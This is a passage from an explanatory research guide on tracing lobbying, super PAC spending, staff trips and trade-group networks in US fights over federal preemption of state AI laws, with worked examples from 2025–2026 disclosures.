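Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced the 1946 law with a more detailed system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The current rules are in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), published by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who collect the reports.

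Under the Act, someone is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of the time they spend on that client over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior executive-branch official about legislation, rules or similar matters. Communications with most career civil servants don't count. A company that discussed the FTC's draft statement on state AI laws only with the agency's career staff would have made no lobbying contacts.

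Registration also depends on spending. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client but does not have to register for one that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if its lobbying costs $16,000 or less a quarter.

The conditions apply to each person separately, so they miss some lobbying. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One spends 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some of the contacts, while the other spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

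People who do register mostly seem to file accurately. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest yearly audit by Congress's auditors, estimated that 94 per cent of quarterly reports had documents to support the income or expenses in them, and 80 per cent had documents to support the names of the lobbyists. About 22 per cent of reports may have failed to disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job. But the law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, so nobody knows how many there are.

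### What the quarterly report contains

The lobbying report, form LD-2, is due 20 days after the end of each quarter. A lobbying firm files one for each client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists files one for itself. The report lists a general issue code such as taxes or trade, a written description of the specific issues, the lobbyists who worked on each general issue, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and a total dollar amount. AI has no code of its own, so filers mention it in the written description.

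A lobbying report's description of the issues lobbied on is supposed to make sense without further research. The guidance says a bill number alone is not enough, because a client may care about only one provision of a very long bill. An entry such as "H.R. 1, provisions on artificial intelligence" (an invented example) would be more informative, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the client wanted the moratorium on state AI laws kept or removed.

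| Question about the preemption fight | What the report gives | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the client for or against? | Nothing | Public letters, testimony, interviews |
| How much did it spend on preemption? | One total for all issues | Rarely available |
| Which lawmakers did it contact? | "House" or "Senate" | Calendars, emails, records requests |
| Who gave it strategic advice? | Nothing, if the adviser isn't a lobbyist | Interviews, company statements |
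| Did it pay for advertising? | Usually nothing | Advertising archives |

Unreported advice is common enough that lobbyists' clients discuss it openly. Ian Kalin, chief executive of the defence company TurbineOne, works with Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate was among the top 20 firms by AI lobbying revenue in 2025, but it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the company's fees don't appear in any lobbying report, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

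The Act also leaves out most grassroots lobbying, or urging the public to contact officials. In the guidance's example, a company plans a campaign for a new road and buys advertisements asking residents to write to their representatives. It must report the cost of producing the plan but not the cost of the media space. Testimony to a committee and written comments to an agency don't count as lobbying contacts either. A campaign like the one Broadband for America paid for in 2017, which flooded the FCC with comments, could therefore be almost absent from lobbying reports.

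Some organisations include grassroots spending in their reports, which makes totals hard to compare. Charities, companies and trade associations may use the definitions in tax law instead of those in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, and the tax definitions cover grassroots and state lobbying. A trade group that files this way can appear to outspend a rival only because its total includes advertising. Researchers should check the box on the form that shows which method was used before ranking filers by spending.

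Adding up reports can also count the same money twice. Suppose a company spends $1 million on its own lobbying staff, pays an outside firm $300,000, and pays dues to a trade association, which spends $200,000 of that money on lobbying. The company must report all $1.5 million. The outside firm reports its $300,000 as income, and the trade association includes the $200,000 in its expenses. Adding the three reports overstates the spending by $500,000.

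Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put the combined lobbying of 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026. If Issue One did not subtract the dues that the companies paid to those associations, the total counts some money twice and the true figure is lower.

### State registers

Federal lobbying reports omit lobbying of state officials, including those who write the laws that Congress might preempt. Each state has its own rules for disclosing that lobbying.

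In California, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter to the Secretary of State. They list the bills they lobbied on and their total payments, but not their position or spending on each bill. In New York, lobbyists report every two months and their clients twice a year. These reports also cover grassroots lobbying and name the officials or offices that lobbyists approached. The most useful reports on the RAISE Act would be those for November and December 2025, when Governor Hochul was deciding what changes to demand.

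According to the San Francisco Public Press, California records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, but the lobbying records alone don't show its position. A researcher who assumed that AI companies lobby against AI laws would have counted the money as opposition. The $200,000 may also include lobbying on other matters in the same quarters, because California's reports don't divide payments by bill.

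Letters to legislators record positions better than lobbying reports do. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters New York legislators received about the RAISE Act supported it. But the number of letters doesn't measure pressure, since Governor Hochul later insisted on a weaker text.

Some states record lobbying clients' positions on bills. Colorado's lobbyists have to state whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill, so there is a record of who took which side on its AI Act. Political scientists have combined records of this kind from 17 states in a dataset called CHORUS, which holds millions of positions on bills. Congress has no equivalent record, so a researcher studying the federal moratorium has to work out each client's position by hand.

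### Counting the people who lobby on AI

The best-known count of AI lobbyists is in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The report shows the usual steps in counting lobbyists and the choices that affect the result. Public Citizen campaigns against preemption, so it had a reason to want a large number, but it published its method.

Tanglis and O'Grady downloaded the reports that lobbyists filed with the House from 2020 to 2025 and searched them for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". Ninety per cent of the lobbyists they found in 2025 matched "artificial intelligence" or a variation such as "AI". Anyone repeating the search has to look for "AI" as a separate word, because "Medicaid" and "airport" contain the same two letters. Filers sometimes correct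 old reports, so the researcher should keep only the latest version of each.

The next step is to combine names that refer to the same client. Tanglis and O'Grady merged Waymo with Google and Red Hat with IBM. Bloomberg Government, which covers Washington for lobbyists and contractors, had to merge two OpenAI legal entities. Matching people can be harder, because two lobbyists may share a name, or one may appear under several spellings. The Office of the Clerk's *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists* (2025) described an ongoing project to modernise the filing system.

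The researcher then chooses what to count. A lobbyist-client pair is one lobbyist working for one client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts as five pairs.

| Unit | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% | A lobbyist taking on more clients |
| Clients | Just over 300 | More than 1,000 | More than tripled | A client hiring more lobbyists |
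| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% | How much work each pair involves |

The number of lobbyist-client pairs grew faster than the number of lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist went from 1.26 AI clients to 1.71. There were 2.68 times as many lobbyists, with 1.36 times as many clients each on average, so the number of pairs rose to about 3.65 times its earlier level, an increase of 265 per cent. Companies that share a lobbyist are also connected, and network studies can map these connections.

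Tanglis and O'Grady often call the pairs "lobbyists", which can mislead. They write that corporate interests had 5,016 lobbyists, or 82 per cent of the total, but there were only 3,570 people, and the 82 per cent is a share of pairs. They also give two growth rates for data-centre lobbyists, 449 per cent and "nearly 500 percent". The higher figure is probably right, because Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) gives an exact 2025 count of 406, which is 497 per cent more than the 68 Tanglis and O'Grady give for 2022.

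The 3,570 people made up 26 per cent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2022. A single mention of AI in one report is enough for a lobbyist to be counted, so a quarter of lobbyists do not necessarily spend much of their time on AI. A hospital group's lobbyist who spent the year on Medicare payments and once raised AI billing tools counts the same as someone who worked on the moratorium every day.

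Some of the growth is probably relabelling. From 2022 to 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the number of all federal lobbyists rose by 1,036. Many of the new AI lobbyists must have been working on other issues before, or on the same issues under another name. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on tech policy had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

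The search also misses people because, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, someone who reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying on data centres. They also describe lobbying that the Act does not require anyone to report. For example, a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents data-centre companies in the rule-making of PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states.

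The 82 per cent corporate share fairly describes who can afford lobbyists, but it is a poor measure of support for preemption. The corporate side includes the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wants stronger protection against AI companies that train on its members' music. It also includes Anthropic, whose chief executive opposed the ten-year moratorium. The other 18 per cent includes universities, unions and advocacy groups.

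### Counting the money

Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from AI-related work in the fourth quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, and almost $130 million over the whole year. Its earlier article, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), put the first three quarters at almost $92 million, which is consistent with the annual total.

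These figures can be too high or too low. Firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so if a client paid $100,000 for work on taxes, trade and one AI provision, the whole $100,000 counts. The keyword list is also broad, including "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". On the other hand, Bloomberg Government left out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying.

The second problem is large for the AI companies. In the first quarter of 2026, each of the three companies below spent about a third of its lobbying money on outside firms. The outside fees and Microsoft's total come from Oprysko (2026), *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. The other totals come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

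| Company, first quarter of 2026 | Total lobbying | Paid to outside firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nearly $2.4 million | $772,000 | 32% |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $490,000 | 31% |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $330,000 | 33% |

Oprysko reported that firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in that quarter, 36 per cent more than a year before. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record for the fourth quarter of that year. The two articles probably used different counting methods, so comparing their figures doesn't show that revenue rose by 40 per cent in three months.

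Companies' own totals kept rising through 2026. In the second quarter Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a record for each company. In the third quarter Meta again spent the most of the big technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

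These increases may have causes other than preemption. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act in July, but Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Commerce Department over export controls that month, and the companies' reports list copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and defence contracts. Many smaller companies hire lobbyists mainly to sell AI tools to the government.

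A lobbying total can reveal little about any one issue, as Meta's 2025 reports show. Nearly the whole fight over the ten-year moratorium took place in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying that quarter, down from $8 million in the first, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). But that total also covers misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety, so Meta may still have lobbied harder on the moratorium than on anything else.

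### Narrowing the search to preemption

To study preemption, a researcher has to search the written descriptions for more specific terms. No single term is good enough.

| Search term | False matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bill number, such as H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill | Everyone who lobbied on its taxes or health spending | Drafts with no number, such as the June 2026 text |
| Section number: 43201 in the House version, 40012 in the Senate's | Lobbying on federal funding in the same sections | Filers who name only the subject |
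| "Moratorium" | Bans on new data centres or on digital customs duties | "Pause", "state AI laws" |
| "Preempt", "preemption", "pre-emption" | Privacy, pesticide labels, bank card fees | "National standard", "federal framework" |

A sensible rule is to keep any description that contains either one of the section numbers or both an AI term and a preemption term, and then read all of those kept to measure the search's precision. Recall is harder to estimate, but a rough test is to check how many of the registered organisations that signed public letters about the moratorium appear in the results. If most don't, the search is probably missing a lot, although some may have signed a letter without lobbying.

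The researcher then has to use each client's public statements to record which side it took. The lobbyist's own statements can't establish a client's position. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm earns more from AI than any other, praised the White House's March 2026 framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). His clients include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, IBM and a company that makes artificial voices, and they may not all agree with him.

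Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that reported lobbying on preemption of state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) called preemption "a dominant subject" of AI lobbying in 2025 but gave no number. The nearest comparison is with data centres, which have a more distinctive name. Cama's *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (2026) found that the number of organisations that reported lobbying on them had doubled in a year.

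Reports on lobbying in the last quarter of 2026, including any response to Trahan's November call for a federal floor, aren't due until January 2027.

### Net neutrality in the lobbying records

Lobbying on net neutrality was easier to search for than lobbying on AI preemption, because "net neutrality" was already a standard phrase by 2005 and had only one meaning. In 2014 the Sunlight Foundation searched for the phrase in lobbying reports from 2005 onward. It found that opponents of net neutrality rules, mostly telephone and cable companies, had filed roughly three times as many reports on the subject as supporters such as Google. The analysts had to decide which side each organisation was on, because the reports didn't record positions.

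The larger side still lost the next round, when the FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in February 2015.

In most FCC rule-making, anyone who meets privately with commissioners or staff has to file a public notice that names those present and summarises the arguments. Lobbying reports omit both the officials' names and the position argued. Congress, where the main fight over AI preemption is taking place, does not require such notices for meetings with its members.

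### Linking reports to bills

Political scientists have built databases that link lobbying reports to the bills they mention. The best known is LobbyView, created by In Song Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers reports since 1999 and gives companies consistent identifiers. Researchers can use it to list every client that reported lobbying on a bill, or to find companies that lobby on the same bills.

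Linking reports to bills is hard because Congress restarts its bill numbers every two years, so each Congress has a new H.R. 1, and some lobbyists give only a bill's title or nickname. Researchers have to use the report's date and the surrounding words to work out which bill it refers to. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, publishes similar data. Neither source includes the client's position, so researchers sometimes add positions that the nonprofit MapLight collected from testimony, letters and news reports.

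Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained several models to recognise lobbied bills from their text alone. They used about 54,000 bills that OpenSecrets listed as lobbied and about 48,000 others, which they assumed nobody had lobbied on. A simple model that weighs how often each word appears was right 78 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 89 per cent when the lobbied group included only bills with at least 50 instances of lobbying.

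The researchers reasoned that lobbying changes a bill's text in recognisable ways. Their figures suggest that much of the result could be explained more simply by lobbyists caring about some subjects more than others. In the sample, lobbyists had worked on 6,943 of 10,307 health bills but only 414 of 4,348 commemorations. Guessing from a bill's subject category alone would be right about 63 per cent of the time. The words that the model relied on most included "insurance", "patent" and the surnames of several members of Congress. These would help to predict which bills attract lobbyists even if the lobbyists had no effect on the text.

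Slobozhan and colleagues also applied the model to bills with no recorded lobbying. They suggested that a high score might help enforcement officials find unreported lobbying. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an early attempt to regulate automated decisions, was among the 25 highest-scoring bills, with a predicted probability of 99 per cent. But they had collected their lobbying data by January 2019, and senators introduced the bill in April, so there could not have been any reports on it yet.

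Even a better version of the model would not help trace lobbying on the 2025 moratorium, because it predicts whether anyone lobbied on a whole bill. The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which attracts thousands of lobbyists whether or not it mentions AI.

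## Campaign money, advertising and funded groups

Lobbying reports leave out election spending, most advertising and free trips for congressional staff. Four other public records cover some of these, each with its own delay.

| Record | What it gives | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | A super PAC's donors, and its spending for or against each candidate | 24 or 48 hours for most spending; weeks or months for donors | A donor can be a nonprofit that names nobody |
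| Form 990, the nonprofit tax return | Total income, grants to other groups, largest contractors | Up to ten months or so after the year ends | Donors' names |
| Online advertising libraries | The advertisement, who paid, roughly how much | Days | Text messages, and platforms that publish no spending |
| House travel disclosures | Sponsor, dates, agenda, cost, aides invited | 15 days after the trip, under House Ethics Committee rules | What people discussed |

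A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to federal candidates. Voters can see its spending almost at once, but they may not learn who supplied the money until after the vote. Between 8 and 11 June 2026, for example, four employees of Anthropic gave a total of about $2.15 million to a network of super PACs that favour AI regulation. Most of the network's money was going into a New York primary on 23 June, but no donor report covering the gifts was due until July.

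### Following one sum to an advertisement

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the largest network of AI super PACs. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the network's donations and is part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from FEC filings and news reports.

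To trace a sum of money, a researcher can check a political committee's receipts and then its payments to other committees. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Think Big raised $5.5 million in its own name but spent $18.7 million, so about $13 million must have come from elsewhere in the network.

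Think Big's spending reports show that it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Each entry gives a date, a purpose and the firm Think Big paid. To find the message, a researcher matches the date and the "paid for by" line to an advertisement in an online ad library or a television station's public file.

The committee pools its money, so nobody can trace a particular donor's dollars to a particular advertisement. That matters little here, because four people supplied 93 per cent of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

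The Brockmans gave as individuals, so the filings do not show that OpenAI paid for anything. Similarly, the tracker's page on the rival network lists $3.15 million beside Anthropic's name, but that figure is the sum of personal gifts from six employees, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

Researchers can also lose track of money before it is spent on advertising. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported, but the super PAC's filing for those months showed about $50 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

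Build American AI is the affiliate most directly concerned with preemption. Gizmodo reported that in November 2025 it launched a $10 million television and online campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI". Its tax return should eventually show its total income, but the public copy will omit the sources.

Advertisements may not reveal the sponsor's aim either. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that never mentioned AI, although it came from an AI-funded group. Public statements are more useful for identifying a sponsor's aim. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, told Fox News that the group supports candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI".

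### Money on the side of regulation

The main rival network is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and also has one super PAC for each party. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, raised $2.9 million from outside donors and spent $16 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that nearly $10 million of the rest of its money came from a nonprofit called Public First Action. The FEC's records list this donor only as "Public First Action, Inc." and don't show who funded the nonprofit.

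Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, and the group does not have to identify the donors of the other $60 million. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, has said that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

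| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Known large donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (to the nonprofit), Anthropic staff |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Election spending in the tracker | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (to October) |
| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores |

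Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". But if Public First Action had already planned to spend $20 million of unrestricted donations on education, Anthropic's gift would free that sum for elections. The public record does not show whether this happened.

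Critics of Anthropic say that the rules it supports would also help its business. Some people sympathetic to regulation have criticized the secrecy around donations. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argued that undisclosed donations are more troubling when a nonprofit passes them to super PACs, which would otherwise have to name their donors.

Philanthropies worried about catastrophic risks from AI also fund this side, mostly its research, advocacy and training rather than its election spending. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Grants from these philanthropies can be easier to trace than gifts to political nonprofits, because private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns and Coefficient Giving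 publishes most of its own.

Some of the reporting on industry money depends on the same donors. Open Philanthropy has funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and paid for the San Francisco Public Press's investigation of the RAISE Act. Anyone can check these outlets' figures against public records, but the funding could affect which campaigns journalists choose to investigate.

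### The campaign around the RAISE Act

The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 it began a campaign against the RAISE Act and other New York bills and planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

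Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the best account of the group's spending, drawing on several records. State disclosures showed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Google's ad library showed almost $60,000 in advertisements against the Act, which people saw more than 6 million times. Facebook's ad library showed between $57,000 and almost $70,000, for about 2 million views. The group also advertised on X, which publishes no spending figures.

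These categories overlap. One of the lobbying contracts covered recruiting people to "champion responsible AI", online petitions and social media work. A researcher who searched only advertising libraries would have missed this work. Text messages leave no public archive. Gounardes, the Act's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that New Yorkers received texts and online advertisements claiming, as he mockingly put it, that "the kids will have no more ice cream".

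The American Innovators Network's petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, has a "Paid for by" line that names the coalition but doesn't show how much each member contributed. Andreessen Horowitz's share of the campaign is therefore unknown.

The American Innovators Network did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment, but its web page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argued that the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs would count spending over a company's whole life and so eventually catch startups. The page asked readers to tell Governor Hochul to veto the bill. After she signed a weaker version, the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, welcomed the governor's amendments in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but said the law still added to a patchwork of state rules.

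Supporters of the bill organised too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, and ParentsTogether arranged a letter to Hochul from more than 150 New York parents.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that Bores co-hosted an October 2025 fundraiser, attended by AI experts and engineers, that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who gave Leading the Future $500,000 that month, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Campaign records can show who gave and when, but with donors on both sides, they cannot show why she preferred California's text.

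Timing is also weak evidence here. In December, Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores the same week that Hochul sent legislators her rewrite, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). But Hochul had to act by the end of the year, and the super PAC had announced in November that it would oppose Bores, so each had a reason to move that month regardless of the other.

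### The Bores race and the midterms

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and came second in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39 per cent of the vote.

Reported spending by AI groups in support of Bores ranges from $13.2 million to $19 million, mainly because the reports count different groups. The lowest figure covers only the Public First network. It matches the analysis of FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which put the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. The highest figure, from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), includes other groups that favour regulation. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported about $15 million for Public First.

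The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but it is hard to credit the super PAC with the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. The network also gained little on policy, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and supported state AI laws. Electing him instead was almost no gain on the preemption scale used earlier. On election night he told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

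The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such campaigns partly signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry will become a target or, from Public First's side, will get support. White made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If they are right, the main effect would be that legislators decide not to introduce some bills, which spending records could not show. A researcher could compare legislators' positions on AI bills before and after the primary, but many other things changed that year, including public opinion about data centres, and could also explain any difference.

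Using White's tracker, Sataua reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Most of the money went to primaries. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent had gone to contested general-election races.

Both camps did poorly in those races. The industry spent the most, $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In Florida's 25th District, Think Big backed the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 on his opponent. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races had lost. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief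 executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Win rates are a bad measure of influence because super PACs choose which races to enter. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

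The $79 million also leaves out a good deal because it covers only spending for or against federal candidates. The Leading the Future committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million this way, which would leave about $43 million, but Stan reported just over $20 million in the bank. The other $23 million or so presumably went to staff, consultants or other groups, and the committees' full reports should list it.

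FEC records can also miss spending on state races, because committees that work on state elections often report to state registers instead. The San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico, reported that Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, mostly to support technology-friendly candidates for state office, and presented the spending as a response to burdensome AI legislation. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found that by June Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, in Texas and Illinois, and that the two holding the $65 million were dormant. A researcher would need to check these findings in state registers. Unspent money may still worry legislators, but the records don't show whether it does.

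There is better evidence that money buys access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman described an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group told offices that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment involved ordinary campaign donors and did not test whether the meetings changed votes.

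### Trips for congressional staff

Travel disclosures are a more direct record of access. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The institute's parent organisation, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade group that lobbies for federal preemption. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

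Shaw wrote that Obernolte and Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act four days after the aides returned. The sponsor's form, filed with the House Clerk (2026), dates the trip from 26 to 28 May, which makes the gap a week. Either way, the 269-page bill was probably close to finished before the trip. The trip could more plausibly have affected how committee staff handled the draft afterwards. The trade group's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said he looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation". His statement is good evidence of what the group wanted, but not that the trip helped the group get it.

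Foushee's aide went on the industry's trip, but the Public First network spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee in 2026. A researcher who checked only the travel form might place her with the industry, and one who checked only the FEC filings might place her with its opponents.

House rules limit sponsors that employ lobbyists to one day of activities, while most other sponsors can offer four days within the United States, according to the House Ethics Committee. The Austin trip lasted three days, which implies that the ITI Institute, unlike its parent, employs no lobbyists. Such arrangements are not new, and Politico's *Lobbyists exploit massive loophole* (2024) described a nonprofit-sponsored retreat at which 11 lobbyists addressed House aides.

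Another sponsor, the Innovative Future Collective, has paid for staff trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that its members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Its form for the Los Angeles trip, filed with the House Clerk (2026), lists a cost of $1,686 for each of three aides.

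Philanthropies concerned with AI risk have gained access through fellowships rather than trips. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology-policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Fellows work in an office for months, but their placements do not appear in travel disclosures. Researchers have to search foundations' grant lists and Horizon's announcements to find them.

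## Network studies of trade groups

Lobbying and donation records treat each company as a separate actor. In the 2025 fight over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, however, companies "largely deferred" to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The article named the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and telecommunications companies. A company that left the lobbying to an association could file reports that never mention the moratorium, and those reports would understate its role.

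Trade associations have the staff to lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. The Information Technology Industry Council had 45, as many as Google.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* shows the same pattern. The committee, whose chairman Ted Cruz championed the moratorium, issued the list in June 2025 with a press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Its 41 entries are 20 business associations, 10 companies or investment firms, 9 think tanks or advocacy groups, and 2 Trump administration officials. Microsoft is absent, although Fred Humphries, one of its vice-presidents, warned that week of 50 states taking "50 conflicting approaches" to AI. A researcher relying on the list would miss Microsoft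 unless they also knew which associations it belonged to.

### From member lists to a network

A two-mode network links two kinds of things, such as companies and the trade groups they belong to. Researchers can build one from member lists, lobbying reports (clients and the lobbyists they hire), joint letters (letters and the groups that signed them) or grant records (funders and the groups they fund). To study the trade groups alone, a researcher "projects" the network by dropping the companies and linking any two groups that share a member.

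Suppose group X has members A, B, C and D, group Y has B, C, D and E, and group Z has D, F and G. A common measure of the tie between two groups, the Jaccard index, is

overlap = shared members / (members of the first + members of the second − shared members)

The bottom line counts each distinct company once.

| Pair | Shared members | Distinct members | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | B, C, D | 5 | 0.60 |
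| X and Z | D | 6 | 0.17 |
| Y and Z | D | 6 | 0.17 |

Projection throws information away. Both of Z's ties depend on company D, but a chart of the three groups alone would not show this.

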